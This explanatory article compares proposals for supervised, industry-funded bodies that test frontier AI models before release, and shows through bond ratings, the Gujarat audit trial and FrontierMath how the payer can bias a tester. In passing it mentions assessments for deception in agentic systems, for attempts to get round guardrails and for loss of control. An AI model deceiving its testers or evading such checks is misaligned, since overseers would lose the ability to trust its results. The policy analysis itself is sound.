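# Industry-Funded Standards Bodies for Frontier AI under Government Oversight

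## What has been proposed, and what kind of body it would be

A standards body for frontier AI is a proposed organization that would write test protocols for the most capable AI models and use them to assess new models before release. The companies that build those models would pay most of its costs, and a US government agency would supervise it. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version on July 14, 2026. Rival designs came out that spring and summer from a Harvard law student, Google's policy staff, OpenAI, the head of Anthropic and the US Treasury. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become a working institution.

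Hassabis published his proposal after the US Commerce Department put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls in June, only days after their launch. Anthropic switched both off and, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without established rules. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and at first gave its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted. A standing body with a published procedure would at least let developers know in advance what they had to show, and to whom. It would not remove the government's export-control power, as TechCentral pointed out, and an administration could still act outside the procedure.

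### What a self-regulatory organization is

Most of these designs borrow from the self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The agency approves the rules, and it can sanction the body and overrule or replace its decisions.

The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how it works. Every brokerage firm must join to trade securities, so more than 3,000 competitors follow the same rules. Their fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA drafts the rules and the SEC approves them. A minor change takes effect on publication, and for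 60 days afterwards the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A rewrite goes through public comment first and often takes a few months. FINRA also examines, investigates and fines its members, and it can permanently bar a broker from the industry. A broker who objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also sets conditions for FINRA's board, which must currently have a majority of directors from outside the industry.

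The name "standards body" can mislead, because Hassabis's body would do much more than a standards organization does in most industries. It would write protocols, but it would also do a regulator's work by testing particular models and, in time, deciding which of them could enter the US market. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, publishes technical specifications that a company may adopt or ignore unless a law or a customer insists on them. It does not inspect companies' products or penalize companies that fall short.

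A government regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), acts on authority that Congress gave it directly, and its staff are public employees. An SRO's authority is delegated. Thomas cites the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule that lets a private body help govern an industry only if a public agency has the final say. Without that agency, an SRO would be a voluntary industry association. AI already has one, the Frontier Model Forum, which included every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI when Thomas wrote. The Forum coordinates risk management among its members, but no statute backs it, so a member that dislikes a rule can leave.

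Auditors and third-party evaluators have even less power. They report their findings for others to act on, and cannot bind a developer to a rule or fine it for breaking one. Brundage (2026) observes in a paper on frontier AI auditing that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. An auditor checks such claims, and the practices behind them, against stated criteria. A third-party evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests the model itself, such as the research non-profit METR.

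Hassabis would have a single body act as both evaluator and rule-writer. This saves time and avoids duplicating expertise. But when the same staff write a test, run it and announce the result, the supervisor may be the only party with both the access to see that the test was poor and the standing to object.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) gives a short, usable definition of the supervised type: private, industry-funded bodies whose binding rules are subject to a government agency's "ultimate veto". Google chose its examples less carefully. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid under a federal energy commission, fits the definition well, but the American Medical Association does not, because doctors don't have to join it and are licensed by state boards.

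### Hassabis's proposal, clause by clause

Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* discusses the standards body in only a few paragraphs and hedges most of the key phrases. Some press accounts dropped these hedges.

Hassabis suggests that the US could model the body on "a federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation" (SRO), and gives FINRA as his example. In a partnership, the government may hold seats, contribute money and share in the work, whereas an SRO belongs to its members and the government oversees it from outside. Hassabis does not choose between the two or name the federal agency that would oversee the body.

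Under Hassabis's proposal, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests that yield a score. The body would choose and update the benchmarks, and so would set the boundary of its own jurisdiction. Any organization with a Frontier-class model would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether its models are open or closed. An open model is one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and run. Start-ups and academics with weaker models would be exempt. Google's June paper starts from a cruder measure, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and replaces it with a capability test later. The advantage of the cruder measure is that a developer can work out before training whether it will cross the line. Under Hassabis's rule, somebody has to run the benchmarks first,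 and he does not say who would run them or what would happen to a developer that never submits a score. The gap is widest for Chinese developers. TechCentral notes that he does not explain how a US body would compel them to take part, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

He writes that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", citing the cost of first-rate technical staff and of computing power for large-scale tests. This wording allows for some public funding, but he names no source for it and gives no formula for dividing the bill among the developers.

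In return, developers would share their models with the body for review "up to 30 days before release", voluntarily at first. Read literally, the phrase sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model five days before launch would comply. Hassabis also doesn't say that the launch must wait for the result. Whether 30 days is long enough depends on what the tests have to establish, which he leaves to the body. Frontier Labs would also be "encouraged" to follow good practice by publishing model cards (documents that describe a model's technical details), keeping strong internal cybersecurity, vetting key personnel and giving safety research enough resources.

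The voluntary phase would end once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". Formalization "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass the assessment before its developer could deploy it in the US market. This is the most consequential step in the plan, but Hassabis does not say who would judge whether the protocol works or on what evidence. The voluntary phase could run for years if the companies were the judges or if the standard of proof were high. Unlike a review that only lists concerns, a test that models must pass needs a pass mark, and he proposes none. He also does not mention the legal authority that a mandatory assessment would need, most plausibly an act of Congress.

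The assessments would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk domains, with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories taking part where national security is at stake. Other tests would check for attempts to get round safety guardrails and for signs of deception in agentic systems (models that carry out tasks on their own). The body would revise its evaluations "perhaps quarterly to start" and retire those that had become too easy. At first it would write the evaluations in consultation with developers, and later it would build its own held-out tests, which developers could not train on because they had not seen them. After a release, developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities.

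Hassabis's essay also says that if the situation were serious enough, the arrangement could be "ratcheted up", to the point of coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary". Hassabis does not say who would decide this. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product normally risk an antitrust case. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate conduct among rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the SRO structure into statute. A voluntary group of AI developers would have no such protection, so the slowdown is the part of the essay's proposal that most needs legislation.

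Several features that people now associate with the plan come from Hassabis's interview with Axios, not from the essay. In the essay, the board "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which could mean as few as two people. In the interview, Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, a much firmer commitment because outsiders can check it. Winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and other credentialed experts would sit beside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. TechCentral then presented the independent majority as part of the plan itself. Hassabis also gave Axios a timetable of "months", with the body ideally operating "before year-end". He said he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, and called the signals from the administration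 "very positive".

Several people who seldom agree praised the essay, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called it "excellent". TechCentral contrasted this praise with the view of Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Wheeler said that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". This criticism of the first phase is hard to answer. Hassabis would presumably reply that a protocol should be tried before it becomes compulsory, which is fair, but only if the first phase has an end.

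### The rival designs

Thomas published the most detailed of the FINRA-style designs on April 29, eleven weeks before Hassabis published his proposal. He wants Congress to create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds, such as for computing power, revenue and research spending, to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The Frontier Model Forum would become that SRO. Each member firm would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

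In his example, a model scores above a set threshold on a benchmark for biological risk. Its developer must then submit the results of a prescribed set of further safety tests and, if these are inadequate, add safeguards or hold the model back. If the developer released the model without completing this process, the Forum could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

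Thomas's argument depends mainly on compulsory membership. He thinks companies skimp on safety because a careful company loses customers and investors to a careless one, and he cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety commitment while competitors were "blazing ahead". A rule that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage, but only among companies the statute can reach, so the difficulty with Chinese developers remains.

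Google's paper calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, and suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as possible supervisors. In the first phase, each developer would publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed the framework, and, before any materially new release, attest to the FARO that it had applied appropriate tests. The FARO would receive the auditor's final report in confidence, after the developer had a chance to address the findings. Substantive audits, for which developers might have to submit their models, would begin only after the FARO had adopted technical standards. A month later Hassabis, who works in the same corporate group, went further than Google's paper by calling for outsiders to have access to models from the first phase.

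Google would also exclude everyday uses of AI, such as chatbots, from the FARO's remit and leave them to existing law and separate measures. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that a company which sorts risks this way is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". The objection applies to every design here with a frontier threshold, including Hassabis's. But a new body is more likely to do its job competently if it has a few dozen models to assess rather than the whole software industry.

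OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes keeping the evaluator inside government. It builds on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, and give it special hiring powers so that it could offer competitive pay. Once CAISI had the capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend mitigations but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the decision, and would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A Congress that opposed the scheme or wanted to save money could therefore weaken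 it by underfunding CAISI, because developers could legally release any model that CAISI failed to evaluate in time.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite view on blocking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, he complains that the political system moves far more slowly than the technology. He proposes "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists four areas the tests would cover: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. An FAA-style government agency could then block a model or pull one already on the market. Amodei's company takes the same position. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*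 describes a framework that ranges from transparency to government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

The Treasury's plan is known only from anonymous sources, cited in a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal carried in the week of Hassabis's essay. They said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help set the safety standards, along with the AI companies. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The report did not specify how the body would be funded or what tests it would run. The choice of the SEC seems odd, because the commission's expertise is in securities markets and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was then a listed company.

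| Design | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: standards body | The body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories on national security | "Mostly" industry | Nobody at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market |
| Thomas: supervised SRO | The developer submits prescribed test results; the SRO or outside auditors check | Industry, through fees | The SRO, or the supervisor if the SRO fails to act |
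| Google: FARO | Developers; auditors check procedures now and models later | Industry | No express power; developers attest before release |
| OpenAI: enlarged CAISI | CAISI, plus assessors that it certifies | Congress, for CAISI; developers retain their own annual auditors | Nobody; the developer decides |
| Amodei: agency on the FAA pattern | Qualified third parties | Unclear for the tests | The federal agency, from the start |
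| Treasury plan, as in Claims Journal | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The designs differ more sharply in the last column than in whether the body is public or private. OpenAI's evaluator is a government office that cannot block a release, but Thomas's SRO could do so as a private body. Hassabis's body would start with less power over developers than OpenAI's CAISI, where evaluation is at least compulsory. In its second phase it would come close to Amodei's agency, except that a private organization would decide whether a model could be released. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* stresses how much the three laboratory heads agree on, and they do agree on the need for outside testing before release. Altman's essay in the Financial Times also proposes a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

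Other writers propose several private bodies instead of one. Under "regulatory markets", a government-appointed expert group sets the outcomes that developers must achieve and licenses private auditors, who must approve a model before deployment. Under "private governance", a developer that joins a government-certified private body gets protection from some lawsuits. Under California's SB 813, a commission would license "independent verification organizations" along similar lines. Thomas argues that all of these proposals turn into an SRO once someone works out the details. For example, the expert group would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether licensed auditors reach valid results, which would duplicate the auditors' work. He has a point about the duplication, but he passes quickly over the purpose of competition among bodies, which is to give everyone else an alternative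 if one body becomes lax.

### From the June order to the December meeting

At the start of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. It outlined a voluntary review system that the government would build with the companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places the order within a day of OpenAI's blueprint. Amodei's essay, the export controls on Anthropic's models, Hassabis's essay and the Treasury plan followed within about six weeks.

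The White House then drafted a second order, which would have set up a public-private regulator, but never issued it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to open opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. 李 adds that the White House afterwards told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. Both writers rely on the same report with unnamed sources, so they do not corroborate each other, though their explanations are compatible.

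On September 9, Lehane announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" while continuing to press Congress for mandatory rules. Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By then, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

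On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the proposed body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and would have no government oversight. According to 李, SAFA would support third-party testing before deployment, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members thought too poorly resourced for the job. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether and wants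 each company to answer for its own products.

Stan describes SAFA as modelled on FINRA, but SAFA would lack the features that make FINRA an SRO. Nobody would approve its rules or hear appeals from its decisions, and no law would oblige developers to join. As planned, it would be a second Frontier Model Forum with more ambitious tasks. It was still a plan in early December 2026. The founders had hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and neither they nor any major news outlet appears to have announced a launch.

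The administration meanwhile took a different approach with the White House Accord, dated September 29 and signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines for carrying it out, which CNA listed from the White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep its models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance. One advantage of the Accord over SAFA is that Meta and Nvidia have signed it. But these milestones don't provide for a shared test or a shared tester, and each company chooses and pays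 its own auditor. Google's proposed FARO would start from roughly the same arrangement, but the milestones include no such body.

A body with compulsory powers would probably need legislation from Congress, which Democrats are about to control. In the November midterm elections they won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, to widen incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus. Democrats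 lack a two-thirds majority in either chamber, so overriding a Trump veto would still take a good number of Republican votes.

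## Who pays, and what the payment can influence

Under the White House Accord and several of the proposed designs, developers pay for their own assessment. This creates a funding conflict, in which the assessor's income depends on the developer whose product it assesses. An assessor who knows where next year's money comes from may soften a report or skip an expensive test without being asked. The strength of this pressure depends on what the developer can do with the money, such as withhold it or move it to a rival assessor.

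### How a payment reaches a finding

A developer has the most direct influence when it can choose among several testing firms. Lenient firms then win customers from strict ones, even if no developer asks for leniency. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select.

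Developers release new models every few months, so a tester that wants the next job has a reason to be lenient on the current one. The developer doesn't have to dispute a finding, because it can hire a different tester next time.

Developers that share a single body can't choose their assessor. But if membership is voluntary, a developer can threaten to leave and withdraw its funding. Members may also vote on the body's budget, which wouldn't let them change a test result but would let them refuse to fund a second biology team or more computing time. Outsiders would rarely notice that a test was never run, because there would be no suppressed finding to discover.

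Testers need computing time and early access to unreleased models. Developers often provide both for free, and this support doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reports that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A tester that offends a developer could lose access to that developer's next model even if the tester's funding stayed the same.

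### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's stopped charging the investors who used its ratings and began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds it graded. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to measure how the change affected S&P's ratings.

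A study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Better company finances can't explain why the difference disappeared, because they would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

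S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974 (more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars). Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better grade. A supervisor who looked only at the average rating could easily have missed which bonds accounted for the rise.

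*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* offers a more favorable explanation for the higher ratings. An issuer with a contract may share more private information with the agency, which may raise its ratings. In that study, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and after the switch to issuer-pay, these agencies' default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Both accounts may be partly right. Private information could well explain higher ratings for weak companies, about which outsiders know least, but it explains less well why the increase should be larger when the fee is larger.

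A frontier developer might be more open with an assessor it pays. That would support payment by developers only if no rule could make them equally open with an assessor someone else pays.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the more polluting factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm they hire and pay. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Under the rules, the state recertifies audit teams every two years, limits each team to 15 plants a year, and bars firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. It can also strike off auditors for filing false reports.

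The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was the 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions covered by the audit rule for mid-sized polluters. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

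The new arrangement changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
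- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, while the average stayed at 45,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The false reporting was especially clear for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the back-check readings were over the limit. Auditors also put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell, presumably because a report of bare compliance was less likely to attract attention than a spotless one.

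Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms. But auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

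Pollution also fell at plants in the new arrangement. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old arrangement. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for the worst violations. A few very high readings at plants in the old arrangement also enlarged the estimated difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap.

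The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes. The researchers introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test each one separately. A central pool might have achieved little if plants had still chosen their auditors, as might random assignment without back-checks. The higher fee may also have mattered, since it gave auditors more to lose. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, since a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, for example, could still take money from the plant on the side. They have some separate evidence on accuracy pay, because reported pollution jumped at plants in the new arrangement just as that pay began. But this evidence rests on timing, as the researchers did not randomize who received the pay.

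The team's policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds preliminary results from a parallel trial in which recently retired officials increased government inspections from about two to four per plant each year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty. More testing by a standards body could likewise have little effect if failing a test had no clear consequence.

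The Gujarat arrangement would be harder to copy for frontier AI. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Far fewer organizations can test a frontier model, and they would keep meeting the same few developers no matter who assigned them. Back-checking a factory also takes only a return visit with the same equipment, whereas two competent teams can test the same model with different methods and get different results. The researchers had raised the money in the pool, so the experiment did not test a pool funded by the assessed companies. The result would probably carry over if those companies had to pay a fixed amount in advance, because they would then have nothing to bargain with, but this is an inference.

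### FrontierMath and METR

AI testing has already had a dispute about what a developer's money buys. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research non-profit, created to test AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was setting aside. OpenAI would receive the text of those 50 problems but not the solutions, so they are not fully held out.

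Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of a new model, o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these arrangements.

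OpenAI funded the math benchmark FrontierMath and already had many of its problems and solutions when its o3 model set a record on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, admitted that his organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said there was a verbal agreement that the materials would not be used to train OpenAI's models.

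The contract gave OpenAI ownership of the problems, access to them that its competitors did not have, and a period in which its role was not disclosed. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch AI adjusted a score. But outsiders could not check the verbal promise, so they had to take the record-setting score partly on trust. A standards body could cheaply avoid this problem by owning its tests and publishing who paid for them. Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsorship from the start. Its *Funders* page now lists a $22.7 million gift in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

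METR, a non-profit evaluator, has tried to avoid taking any money from developers. It relies mainly on donations, and its published policy is that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* page adds that it takes no compensation for risk assessments, and METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Barnes, who heads METR, described a looser earlier policy in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR was then open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

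METR still uses what it calls "significant free tokens", tokens being the small units of text that developers use to measure model usage. Barnes lists free access to models among the organization's conflicting incentives. METR's work depends heavily on that access. Only three of the assessments on its website are labeled "no company involvement", and all three concern open models from DeepSeek or Qwen. Its published assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships with the developer.

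Refusing payment also has a drawback. Barnes writes that fundraising limits METR's hiring at a time when AI companies' pay is soaring. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work, under a clear conflict-of-interest policy. METR's approach suits a research group that can choose which models to examine. Apollo's argument is stronger when review is compulsory, because a body that must review every frontier model cannot turn down an assessment when donations run short.

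### A budget of $300 million

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests roughly $1 million in annual compensation as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. A standards body that employed 200 technical staff at that rate and spent another $100 million a year on computing would need an annual budget of $300 million, before lawyers, offices and security. The headcount and computing bill are illustrative assumptions, but they are enough to show how the source of the money changes a payer's power.

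If three developers shared the cost equally and voluntarily, each would pay $100 million. If one left, the body would lose as much as its whole computing budget, or the pay of 100 engineers, and the other two would each have to pay another $50 million to fill the gap. The body's director would know this when deciding whether to publish a finding unwelcome to one of the developers, even if that developer had never mentioned leaving. FINRA depends much less on any one member because its budget works out at roughly $400,000 per member, although large firms pay far more than small ones.

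Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. The illustrative budget is about 0.04% of that. Capital spending is only a proxy for what a levy on computing would tax, because much of it has nothing to do with frontier AI. Even so, the industry could plainly afford the body, so the main concern is whether any one company could withhold its share.

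### Six ways to raise the money

**Voluntary dues** are the easiest funding to start with because they need no legislation. If every member uses the same body, a developer can't choose a more lenient assessor, but it can leave, and it will probably expect a say in the budget. The founders could weaken the threat to leave by paying several years' dues in advance into an account they don't control. A developer could still refuse to renew, but it could no longer punish a particular finding by immediately cutting off funding.

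**Compulsory fees**, as at FINRA, further reduce a developer's leverage. A developer that stops paying also loses the right to sell its models, so it can't put much pressure on the body by threatening to withhold its fees, even if they make up a large share of the budget. Members may still influence how much the body spends, which is one reason to have a supervisor approve the budget. They may also try to influence who has to join. Thomas points out that incumbents would have an interest in setting the membership threshold to their own advantage, so he gives that decision to the supervisor. A high threshold leaves fewer companies to share the cost and gives each of them more influence.

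**A fee per review** matches income to workload, because a developer that submits more models pays more. Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration on a similar principle. The fee's influence depends largely on whether the developer may choose its reviewer, as it could under plans that call for several private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that these bodies compete on cost and technical standards, among other things, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers.

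Licensing alone may not keep auditors honest. In Gujarat, the state could revoke auditors' licenses, but they still filed false reports on a large scale while the plants they audited hired them. Licensing would work better if the licensing authority regularly repeated some of the tests and acted on discrepancies between the results, but it would then need its own testers.

If there is only one reviewer, the developer can't choose who reviews its models, but the reviewer's income still depends on how many models come in. The timing of the payment also matters. Duflo and colleagues recount that in 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings. Paying first stops a customer from withholding the fee after a bad grade, but the customer can still go elsewhere next time.

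A levy spreads the cost over companies that are not under assessment. US audit oversight is already funded this way. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. The Act funds the PCAOB mainly through a compulsory charge on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. Audit firms pay smaller fees, which cover the processing of their registrations and annual reports. An audit firm that dislikes an inspection therefore has little money to withhold, and a listed company that would prefer a gentler inspector must still pay.

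The levy pays for the inspectors, but each listed company still pays the firm that audits its books. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported a rule requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but the final reform did not include it. *Financial Assurance*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), lists boards like the PCAOB among ideas for AI auditing. If that model were copied on its own, the auditors of AI developers would be well supervised, but the developers would still choose them.

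Thomas would levy companies that provide computing power and let them pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would then also cover foreign and open-weight models running on US infrastructure. Congress would set upper and lower limits, as a percentage of spending on computing, to keep the body from growing unchecked or running out of money. The lower limit matters more for independence because it keeps a hostile budget vote from closing the laboratory.

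As Thomas argues, the levy would dilute any single developer's leverage. But the companies paying it would have closer ties to the developers than listed companies have to one another's auditors. Google is a large provider of computing and owns Google DeepMind, while Microsoft and Amazon hold stakes in leading developers. These companies would still have an interest in the findings, although they would have lost the easiest way to act on it.

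**A central pool that assigns assessors** is the design closest to the Gujarat experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms directly. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. An auditor's next job would therefore come from the clearinghouse rather than from the developer it had just examined. The fees are also meant to help new auditing firms enter the market, because assignment does little if there are only two firms to choose from.

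Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund under an independent non-profit. To qualify, assessors would need a record in adversarial testing and strong internal security. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent because an outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran it independently at first.

The opt-in fee is the clearinghouse's weak point, because a developer that expects a harsh audit can decline to take part unless something else keeps it in. Developers will also want to reject auditors they do not trust with an unreleased model. Sometimes they will be right, but an unlimited veto would give them back the choice of assessor. The clearinghouse could ask for a reason and decide whether to accept it. It would also need something like back-checks, since the Gujarat team showed that the whole package worked, but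 did not show that assignment and a pool would be enough on their own.

With public funding, legislators set the budget and developers have no role in it. The main danger is then underfunding, as with OpenAI's plan for CAISI. Public funding doesn't guarantee access either, because a developer that pays CAISI nothing can still decide what CAISI sees under a voluntary agreement.

| Funding design | What it prevents a developer from doing | What a developer may still do |
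|---|---|---|
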